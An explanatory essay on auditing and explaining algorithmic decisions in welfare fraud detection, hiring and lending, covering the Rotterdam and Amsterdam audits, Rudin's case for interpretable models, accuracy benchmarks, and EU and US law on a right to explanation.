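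In March 2023, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an investigation of a model that Rotterdam had used from 2017 to 2021 to look for welfare fraud. The model had 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. In some investigations, officials visited people's homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

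The journalists spent nearly two years getting the material. Rotterdam gave them the code and the trained model but refused to share the training data, citing privacy. It sent a web file with charts of each input. The file's source turned out to contain the real records, without names. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most city governments are less forthcoming.

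With the model and the records, Lighthouse could run two tests. In the first, it compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children. In the second, it made two copies of the full set of records and changed one trait, for instance making everyone a parent in one copy and nobody a parent in the other, then ran both copies through the model.

Parents' share of the high-risk group was about 1.7 times their share of the records. In the copies, parents of one child were overrepresented by a factor of only 1.09, so most of the excess seems to have come from other things that tend to go with having children. Women scored 0.01 higher than men on average in the real records, but almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, so other differences between men and women partly hid the effect of gender. When the journalists changed all the inputs about Dutch proficiency together,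 people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged.

Like changing Ana's group label, the second test can miss a proxy, so the first is still necessary.

The data also revealed a fault that comparing scores could not have explained. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people scored higher. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model had little evidence about the people it treated most harshly. The code included a check for unequal treatment of different groups, but the city confirmed it had never used the check.

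Rotterdam didn't release the records of who had committed fraud, so Lighthouse couldn't compare error rates or tell whether the higher scores were accurate for any group. The copies may also have contained unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The city accepted the general findings and said its own tests had suggested the same. It had stopped using the model in 2021 after failing to remove the bias.

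Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published in 2025, shows how to test for discrimination without sharing personal records. The journalists designed the tests, and Amsterdam ran them on its own records and returned only the totals. This method doesn't depend on leaks, but it does require trusting the city's figures.

The Amsterdam audit also shows how quickly an audit's results can go out of date. The city's first model wrongly flagged too many applicants with non-Western nationalities, so the city retrained it, and a test on past applications suggested this had worked. In a live pilot in the summer of 2023, the retrained model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city shelved it that November.

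### Are algorithms easier to investigate than people?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect. They imagine a real estate company that has hired fewer women than men. Its managers say they valued work experience, which the men had more of, and a plaintiff's lawyers call that an excuse invented afterwards. The managers may be lying, or may not know why they chose as they did. Nobody can rerun a manager's decision with the applicant's sex changed, as they could with an algorithm's.

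If the company had used an algorithm, experts could do that. They could also check what its developers had trained it to predict. Suppose the developers had chosen sales in an employee's first year, and this choice put women at a disadvantage. The experts could retrain the algorithm to predict sales over two years. If the disadvantage disappeared and the company's total sales hardly changed, the company would struggle to defend its original choice. This test provides evidence about whether the disparity is justified, which a comparison of hiring rates does not.

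The pymetrics study supports the point that an algorithm's decisions can be rerun in ways that human decisions can't. Bommasani and colleagues had the company run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and found that every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 of them. The same test would be impractical with human recruiters, because 495 of them would have to assess 939 people for jobs those people hadn't applied for.

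But the argument applies to well-regulated algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues say that companies would have to store the training data and other components, and let outsiders examine and experiment with them. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Chicago Booth adds that storing so much data can be expensive and that companies will be reluctant to reveal how their algorithms work. Rotterdam released its data by accident, and pymetrics volunteered. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from volunteering.

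Auditors also need to know which group each person belongs to, but records often omit this, as they did for most pymetrics applicants and for age in the Workday case. A company that avoids collecting such data to protect applicants also makes itself harder to audit.

Many systems mix algorithms with human judgment, which weakens the argument further. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a public job service in Barcelona whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and then pick a shortlist. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies. Men and women did equally well overall, but in mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist at 0.79 times the rate of men.

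The audit couldn't separate the platform's effect from the staff's. The vendor didn't share how its matching works, and the staff kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for choosing people. About 24 percent of the records also lacked the candidate's gender. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although that age group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's labor force. Galdón-Clavell needed outside population figures to notice this, because comparing the recorded candidates with each other can't reveal who is missing from the records.

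### What a group finding means for one person

If the invented lender had refused group B at the same rate as group A, it would have refused 2 of the 50 people in the sample instead of 16. The audit therefore suggests 14 extra refusals, but it doesn't identify the 14 people. Who they were depends on what the lender should have done instead. If it had ignored addresses and refused everyone with low savings and a short tenure, it would still have refused Ana but approved a neighbor with a short tenure and good savings.

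Bommasani and colleagues calculate that pymetrics' models would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants if they had recommended every racial group for those positions at the highest group's rate. Black applicants who weren't recommended can't tell from this number whether their applications were among the 11,513.

Equal rates don't guarantee that an individual is treated fairly either. Lepri and colleagues point out that two groups can have equal approval rates while a creditworthy person in one has a worse chance than a similarly creditworthy person in the other. The lender could equalize its rates by approving 14 of the refused applicants at random and still refuse Ana.

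*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tries to narrow the search by looking for individual decisions that would flip in a counterfactual test. It compares how many of the harmful decisions reviewers would find, for the same amount of work, using this test or reviewing people simply because they belong to a disadvantaged group. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, as long as the test doesn't overlook proxies.

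A finding about the group can still help Ana. If it required the lender to justify the gap, as the employer had to in *Danfoss*, she could ask how that justification applies to her.

### When explanations make an audit cheaper

Explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model uses applicants' addresses, and can submit any invented application. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in the address. If the address changes the decision in one pair out of 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one pair with different decisions.

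*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) proves that a single counterfactual is enough to tell whether a linear model, which adds up weighted features and applies a threshold, uses a given feature. The counterfactual is the nearest input that gets a different decision, and in a linear model its features differ from the original's in proportion to their weights. If savings have a weight of 3 and a neighborhood rating has a weight of 4, a rejected applicant's counterfactual has 3 more units of savings for every 4 more units of the rating. If the rating has a weight of zero, the rating stays the same, and the auditor knows that the model ignores it.

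Other explanations help less. In the worst case, the auditor learns nothing from anchors beyond the decisions themselves, although typical anchors significantly reduced the number of questions in Yadav and colleagues' experiments. For a decision tree, the auditor may need about as many questions as the tree has branching points and endpoints.

The one-question result wouldn't apply to the invented lender, because its features are yes-or-no and its formula has a joint term. Ana's counterfactual might change only her tenure, even though the model also uses her address. The proof also assumes that the model's owner answers truthfully, so explanations are most useful to a regulator that can choose its own test cases and punish false answers.

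## Must high-stakes decisions use models that cannot be explained?

Audits and explanation methods mostly start with a model that has already been chosen. A lender could instead choose an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation, as Ana can with the invented lender's formula. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions should use interpretable models whenever the stakes are high, instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards.

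### Rudin's case

She mainly criticizes explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the first, as LIME does. If the simpler model matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. So it must be wrong in some cases, and the person who gets the explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

An imitation can also match a model's outputs while calculating them differently. When ProPublica investigated COMPAS, it fitted a formula to the scores that included race as well as age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are both correlated with race. In her view, ProPublica mistook a trend in the scores for part of the calculation.

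This objection is weaker against counterfactuals. "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" can be exactly true of a model without imitating it. Rudin still thinks counterfactuals are insufficient, partly because decision-makers often know things that aren't in the data. COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see that she had to consider the seriousness herself.

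Complicated models also give staff more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries. If staff get each one wrong 1 percent of the time, independently, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73 percent. With a three-entry model, it would be 3 percent. Glenn Rodríguez's form had one such mistake, a wrong answer to question 19.

### Following a rule list and a point score

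Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that predicts whether someone in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

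The first rule doesn't apply to a woman of 22 with two prior offenses, but the second does, so the model predicts an arrest. If she reaches 24 with the same record, no rule applies and the prediction changes. Anyone can also see that the list uses sex, because it predicts an arrest for a man of 19 with a clean record but not for a woman of the same age and record.

An algorithm called CORELS produced this list from data. It looks for the list that minimizes

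share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate on the past cases by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to test one by one, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to discard most of them untested. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

An additive model works differently. It gives each feature its own function and adds up the results:

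score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each function can be a curve, so a feature may raise the score over part of its range and lower it elsewhere. One chart per feature then shows the whole model. Some additive models also include a few terms for pairs of features, such as the invented lender's S × P.

A point score is the simplest kind. Rudin gives one for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds 1 point for two or more prior arrests, another for five or more, 1 for any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and 1 for an age of 18 to 24. It subtracts 1 point from the age of 40. The total converts to a risk as follows:

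risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − points))

A man released at 22 with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets 1 point for the arrests and 1 for his age. With 2 points, his risk is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent. With the same record, he would have 1 point and a risk of 50 percent at 30, and 0 points and a risk of 27 percent at 45.

Rule lists lose some of this detail. The single rule "refuse anyone with a short tenure who lives in D" would reproduce every decision the invented lender makes, but it would not distinguish Ana, at 0.60, from a neighbor at 0.45.

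### Why a good simple model may exist

Rudin gives a technical reason to expect that simple models can be about as accurate as complex ones. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which is also why equally good models can make different predictions about Ana. If this set of good models is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes some that a simpler function could closely approximate. That function would be nearly as accurate, so it would belong to the set too.

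This is a conjecture, as she acknowledges by writing "probably". A large set could consist entirely of complicated models. The argument is most convincing for outcomes that depend heavily on things nobody recorded. Whether a borrower defaults may depend on an illness two years later, which limits the patterns even the best model can find. When the inputs almost completely determine the outcome, as in many physical measurements, extra complexity can help more.

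The same abundance of good models also causes a problem for Rudin's argument. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares three additive models of the COMPAS data that are about equally accurate but show very different patterns in it. A defendant could understand exactly how any one of them works and still learn little about what leads to rearrest. An institution could also choose the model whose charts look most respectable.

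The paper also found that additive models using few features often do worse on the rarer categories in the data. A feature that matters a lot to a small group barely affects average accuracy, so an algorithm that penalizes every extra term may drop it.

### How much accuracy do simple models lose?

Interpretable models seem to lose no accuracy on the COMPAS data. If a medium or high score is treated as a prediction of reoffending, ProPublica's figures for Black and white defendants imply that COMPAS was right in 4,003 of 6,150 cases, or 65 percent. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported 67 percent accuracy for a linear model that used only age and the number of previous convictions. Rudin reports that the rule list's error rates are also similar to those of COMPAS.

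All of these are rather poor predictors, since assuming that nobody would be rearrested would have been right 53 percent of the time. COMPAS also isn't a modern machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Beating COMPAS is therefore a reason for courts not to pay for it, but is little evidence of how a rule list would compare with the best current methods.

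In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model to predict whether borrowers would default, and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as the opaque ones.

Larger comparisons are less favorable to explainable models. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and chose 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks. They tested 16 types of model, including the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which adds together a curve for each input and terms for pairs of inputs. They also tested CatBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and several pretrained models. A pretrained model has already learned from many other tables, so it can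 make predictions from a new one without further training.

They scored each yes-or-no task by the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The table converts some of their results into wrongly ranked pairs per 1,000. The last column gives the best pretrained model they ran on each task.

| What the models predict | EBM | CatBoost | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
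| Default by credit card customers | 217 | 215 | 212 |
| Credit risk of German borrowers | 218 | 205 | 210 |
| Which customers will leave a company | 76 | 80 | 72 |
| Airline passengers' satisfaction | 14 | 5 | 5 |

For credit card default, the additive model ranks two more pairs wrongly than CatBoost. An ordinary linear model ranks 255 wrongly, so the curves and pair terms account for most of the improvement. The additive model's worse result on the German data is well within the normal variation between test runs, since there are only 1,000 borrowers. The airline gap is real, and the additive model makes nearly three times as many mistakes.

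The gap can also be large for physical measurements. For predictions of the noise made by an aircraft wing section, the additive model's typical error was 1.96 decibels, compared with 1.33 for CatBoost and 1.11 for the best pretrained model.

Pretrained models have since improved a lot. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the TabArena leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, which uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that expresses how often one model should beat another. The additive model has a rating of 1,220, CatBoost 1,389 and the best pretrained model 1,957. These ratings imply that the additive model loses to CatBoost on about 73 percent of datasets and to the best pretrained model on about 99 percent.

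Elo ratings count wins but not their margins, so winning by two pairs in a thousand counts as much as winning by two hundred. The leaderboard also reports how far the best method's error is below each model's, on average. This gap was 15 percent for the additive model and 8 percent for CatBoost in 2025, and had grown to 21 and 17 percent by October 2026 as the best methods improved.

Other studies disagree partly because they use different datasets and compare different models. *TabTune* (2025) reports that pretrained models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. This means that accuracy doesn't always require an opaque model, but interpretable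 models could still often be slightly less accurate.

A lender that wants an interpretable model can't just look up the best type. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. The methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train. A bank can easily spare a few more hours of computing, but it may have more trouble finding analysts who can build and check several such models.

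Researchers are also trying to get some of the benefits of pretraining without the opacity. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, that uses a pretrained model to produce all the curves of an additive model in one pass.

### Photographs and free text

The accuracy gap is much larger when the input is a photograph. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, a linear model applied directly to the pixels gets about 40 percent right, while the best neural networks get more than 99 percent. A single pixel means nothing without its neighbors, so even an accurate short rule about pixels wouldn't help anyone understand a decision.

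Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages here, but she thinks networks can be made more readable. Her group built one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of the photographs it was trained on. It may match one patch to the head of a clay-colored sparrow and another to the throat, then add up the weighted similarities for each species. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from. They are only partly readable, though, because they also learn how to measure similarity. A user can see that a network matched two throats without knowing what made them similar.

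Free text raises the same difficulty. Burrell's spam filter shows that a list of word weights can sort some messages, but no rule list can determine from a benefit claimant's letter whether her circumstances have changed. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that Rudin wrote when institutions could still choose between readable and opaque models, and that language models have removed that choice in many domains.

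Leonelli proposes dividing the work between two models. A language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the claimant's documents. A separate model with a published structure would then calculate whether she qualifies, and send inconsistent facts back to be checked. The claimant could challenge a particular fact or step. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has yet found a reliable way to translate language into these facts, and he offers the design as a research program without test results. Even so, the design suggests that institutions have more choice than he implies, because an agency could apply the income limit without an opaque model even if it needs one to read a letter.

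### The asthma patients

In the 1990s, Rich Caruana worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. His neural network was the most accurate model, ranking about 86% of pairs of patients correctly, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple statistical method.

Another model in the project learned readable rules from the same patients, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew this was wrong and dangerous. Hospitals had often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their death rate.

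The network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it by inspecting the network. Caruana's team could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns they didn't know about, so they recommended against using the network on patients, despite its accuracy.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on pneumonia data. It was about as accurate as a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but this time the doctors could see the term and change it.

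Doctors can see the mistake in the chart, but they need other medical evidence to find the right number. Suppose that 10 percent of ordinary patients die, and that 15 percent of those with asthma would die without intensive care but only 6 percent die with it. Because the asthma patients received intensive care, asthma appears to lower the risk by 4 points in the data. If the doctors delete the asthma term, the model gives these patients a risk of 10 percent, which is still too low for deciding whether to send them home, since their risk without intensive care is 15 percent.

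Checking the model's accuracy on other past patients wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same treatment. Rudin describes a similar problem with a neural network that analyzed X-rays. It had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed this, which is a significant concession because she wants people to stop explaining opaque models.

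### Readable models can still discriminate

Amsterdam's abandoned welfare fraud model was an Explainable Boosting Machine, the same kind of additive model that TabArena tested. It used 15 features and left out nationality, and staff could see how much each feature had added to an applicant's score. Even so, the first version was biased against people with non-Western nationalities, and the retrained version was biased against Dutch applicants in the live pilot.

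Reading the model couldn't have shown whether it was fair. Its charts show how each feature changes the score, but not how common the feature is in each group or how many of the people the model flags have done nothing wrong. Similarly, nobody could work out the gap in refusals between groups A and B from the invented lender's formula. Nobody could have predicted from Amsterdam's charts that the bias would reverse either, because that depended on who applied during the pilot.

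Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, whose scoring led to an important EU court ruling, has also moved toward a readable model. Its newer score adds up points for 12 criteria, and consumers can see how many points they got for each. This is another simple model meant for very large-scale use, but consumers can't tell from their points whether the score is accurate or fair.

The score may underestimate how likely recent immigrants are to repay. Its criteria include the age of a person's oldest bank contract, the age of their oldest credit card and how long they have lived at their current address. Someone who recently moved to Germany is likely to do badly on all three, even with a good salary and no missed payments. That person could see exactly where they had lost points, but finding out whether the score underestimates recent immigrants in general would require comparing their repayment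 rate with that of other people with the same score.

### When accuracy matters more

Suppose an opaque model misses 50 of every 1,000 cancers and the best explainable model misses 100. Most patients would presumably choose the opaque model, because detecting their cancer matters more to them than an explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments that doctors can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilizes mood.

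The same reasoning supports relying on any opaque model that does well in tests. But Huang and Grote point out that such models often fail in practice, because circumstances change or the model relied on a misleading pattern. Some researchers use explanations to find these failures, while others think better data cleaning or detecting unfamiliar cases would be more efficient.

Drugs and predictive models are usually tested differently. A clinical trial gives the drug to some patients and not others, so it measures what the drug does. The usual test of a predictive model measures only how well it predicts what happened to past patients, and Caruana's network passed that test. London's argument would justify using an opaque model that had reduced deaths in a trial, but it gives much less support to one that has only predicted past outcomes well.

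Lending also differs from cancer screening, where the doctor and patient both want the scan read correctly and a biopsy can confirm the result. A more accurate lending model mostly benefits the lender, while much of the harm from an error falls on the applicant who is wrongly refused. The lender never finds out that she would have repaid.

Small losses of accuracy still matter to the people affected. Suppose an opaque model is wrong about 200,000 of a million applicants and a readable one is wrong about 202,000. The readable model will still lead to fewer wrong decisions if it helps applicants and staff find and reverse over 2,000 more mistakes than they would with the opaque one, or about 1 percent of the total. Whether it does depends on the kind of mistake. Readability helps people find a wrong address or a faulty rule, but it can't show which applicants with a risk of 0.45 would have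 repaid.

### Is it a double standard?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is a double standard to require more explanation from algorithms than from people, who can explain little about their own decisions. Nobody can inspect a loan officer's brain. Officers can give reasons when asked, but they may have invented them afterwards, perhaps without realizing it. If society accepts such reasons from officers and judges, Zerilli and colleagues see no good ground for demanding to see the inner workings of a machine.

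Huang and Grote mention critics who extend the argument to institutions. They argue that businesses, public agencies and even scientists are rarely as transparent as a strong right to explanation would require. Applying that requirement only to algorithms could push institutions toward human decisions that are less accurate and no better explained.

One could remove the inconsistency by asking more of human decision-makers. If a loan officer can refuse someone without giving a reason anyone can check, that may be a fault in how banks treat people. But this would hold people and models to the same standard, and there are reasons to ask more of a model that an institution applies to millions of people.

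When several lenders use the same model, they repeat its mistakes. Suppose five loan officers at different banks each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.10⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the five banks use the same model, with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 10. Real officers share some prejudices, so the difference is less extreme in practice, but an applicant refused by one officer still has a better chance with another officer than with another copy of the same model.

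Cost is also a reason to use readable models. A loan officer must spend time explaining each decision, so the total cost rises with the number of applicants, but an institution builds a readable model only once. If making the model readable costs an extra $1 million and it makes 10 million decisions, the extra cost is 10 cents per decision.

A model used on this scale is also more like a regulation than one official's judgment. Governments usually publish the rules for who qualifies for a benefit, even though they can't publish a caseworker's thoughts. An agency that replaces a published income limit with an opaque score therefore gives people less information than they had before. Asking it to publish the new rule would hold the model to the same standard as the regulation it replaced. This argument is strongest for public agencies, since private lenders have never had to publish all their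 criteria.

Rudin doubts that companies will choose readable models on their own, because it is difficult to charge for a list of three rules. The company selling a complicated score also isn't harmed when a mistake keeps someone in prison. Górski notes that organizations have much less motivation to explain their systems when no law requires it. He cites a survey of lawyers' use of AI in which effectiveness mattered more than explanation.

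Rudin considers two rules. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Someone would have to decide what counts as equal, and Rudin warns that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from useful work. The weaker one would only require a company that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A credit card company would then have to disclose whether its opaque model prevented nine or two mistakes in every thousand pairs.

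## What explanation can a person demand by law?

Rudin's rules would limit which models an institution can use, but existing law mostly leaves that choice to the institution and lets people ask questions after a decision. How much Ana could learn about the lender's refusal depends on whether she lives in the European Union or the United States, on where the lender got its information, and sometimes on whether a person took part in the decision.

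### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way, such as refusing a loan. An institution can use such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must also let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human look at it.

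Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to such decisions can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences for them. The institution normally has one month to answer, or three if the request is complicated.

Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their data, even if no software made a decision, and Article 16 lets them have mistakes corrected. If Ana's file contains an old address in district D, these simpler rights help her most, because she could see the address, have the lender correct it and contest the refusal.

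Scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR also gives people a right to an explanation of their own decision. Górski notes that the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble. Some national courts took a narrow view. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court required a company to disclose only the weights it used across all cases. That is a global explanation, so Ana couldn't learn from it what happened in her case.

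### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender refused a loan to a German consumer, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the features and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to give OQ a useful answer, because only the lender had made a decision, and it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. But in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. SCHUFA itself then has to explain the score.

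Ana doesn't need this ruling, because the invented lender calculates its own scores. It matters more to people whose scores come from a company they have never dealt with. The reasoning could extend to a European case like Kistler's dispute with Eightfold, but only if employers rely heavily on the scores. An employer whose recruiters read every application could argue that it doesn't rely heavily on them.

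### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In the second case, a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that CK wasn't creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the order thought the company had already disclosed enough. The Vienna court that took up the dispute said the disclosed information even suggested that CK's credit was good.

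The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people have a "genuine right to an explanation". A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

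This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender could tell Ana how much another address or a longer tenure would have lowered her risk. But the Court didn't specify which changes a company has to report. If the lender mentioned only tenure, Ana could object that it hadn't explained the principles it actually applied, since it approves people with short tenures who live elsewhere. However, she could only make that objection if she already knew about the role of D.

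The Court also limited when companies can withhold information as a trade secret. A company that considers some of the information secret has to give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. Austria couldn't keep a rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. Ana's lender could therefore still try to keep its weights secret, but it couldn't refuse to answer just by calling them a trade secret.

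### New European rights

The EU's revised consumer credit directive has applied since November 20, 2026. Article 18(8) covers any credit assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask the lender to review the decision.

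Górski points out that the directive's test is much easier to meet than that of Article 22 of the GDPR. If an employee considered Ana's score alongside other evidence before refusing her, the lender could argue that Article 22 didn't apply because software hadn't decided alone. The directive would still apply because software had helped make the decision.

Article 18(3) of the directive may be more useful to Ana. It requires lenders to use relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about a consumer's income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". She could argue that living in D isn't one of her financial circumstances. The lender would probably reply that the address predicts default, and courts would have to decide whether that is enough.

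The directive excludes mortgages, so it wouldn't help Aisha, whose bank had the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. It also takes effect through national laws, so if Ana's country is late in passing one, she generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private lender.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an institution bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

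Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Since Article 86 covers only decisions made using such systems, people will probably have to wait for that right too.

The delay makes little difference to Ana. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and Górski concludes that the consumer credit directive applies instead for credit scoring. Article 86 could matter more to job applicants, because it doesn't require software to have made the decision alone, so they would keep the right to an explanation even if a recruiter signed the rejection.

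### Why American lenders have to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has a much older requirement, which Congress added in 1976, that lenders give reasons for their decisions. The Senate committee behind the change called it a "strong and necessary adjunct" to the Act's purpose of preventing discrimination. The committee expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. It also thought reasons would help applicants correct mistakes and learn how to improve their credit.

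A loan officer who refused a woman because she was divorced would have had to admit it or make up another reason. The hypothetical lender can truthfully cite job tenure every time, so the requirement to give reasons is better at exposing a person's prejudice than the effects of a proxy.

The Act covers both automated and human decisions, and applicants don't have to ask whether a lender used AI. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender can include the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request them. If the applicant requests them, the lender must answer within 30 days.

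The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) told members of Congress in August that a lender's reasons must be specific and state the principal grounds for its decision. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled that GMAC's explanation was inadequate when it told a rejected car buyer that his "credit references are insufficient". A lender that breaks these rules may have to pay for the harm it caused, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case.

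### How lenders choose the reasons

Lenders usually keep a list of standard reasons, called reason codes, and match them to the factors that lowered an applicant's score. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways of choosing which factors to report. The lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and then report the factors on which the applicant did worst by comparison.

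The highest-risk applicants that the invented lender approves have a risk of 0.35. They have low savings, a short tenure and an address outside D. Ana has the same savings and tenure, so her address is the only reason under the first method.

The second method is less clear. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average applicant gets 0.075 for savings, 0.05 for tenure and 0.0625 for the joint term S × P. Ana gets 0.15, 0.10 and 0.25, so she does worst on the joint term. But that term combines two factors, so the lender has to decide which one to give as the reason.

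| How the lender compares Ana | Savings | Tenure | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| With people who just passed | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| With everyone, counting the joint term as tenure | 0.075 | 0.2375 | 0 |
| With everyone, counting the joint term as address | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.1875 |

A lender that didn't want to mention the address could choose the second row and report tenure and savings. Ana could challenge this, because the commentary doesn't allow lenders to omit a principal reason, and the lender would have approved her at another address. Again, she would first have to find out that the address mattered.

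The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The invented lender could still name all three of its features, but a lender whose model uses hundreds will usually have to omit most of them. Lenders also don't have to explain how a factor counted against someone. A notice can give "length of employment" as a reason without mentioning how long would have been enough.

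The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives applicants further rights. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that when a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. Ana could find her old address this way if it came from a credit bureau, but she might not be able to if it came from the lender's own records, because US federal law, unlike European law, gives people no general right to a copy of their data.

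### Does a complex model excuse a lender?

In 2022 the CFPB published a circular on lenders that use complex algorithms. Chase reported in *CFPB*, a short news article, that the agency held that these lenders still have to give detailed reasons, even if they don't fully understand their own models. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to pick a reason from the government's sample form unless it reflected their real reason.

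The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the agency described the withdrawal in its notice as "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

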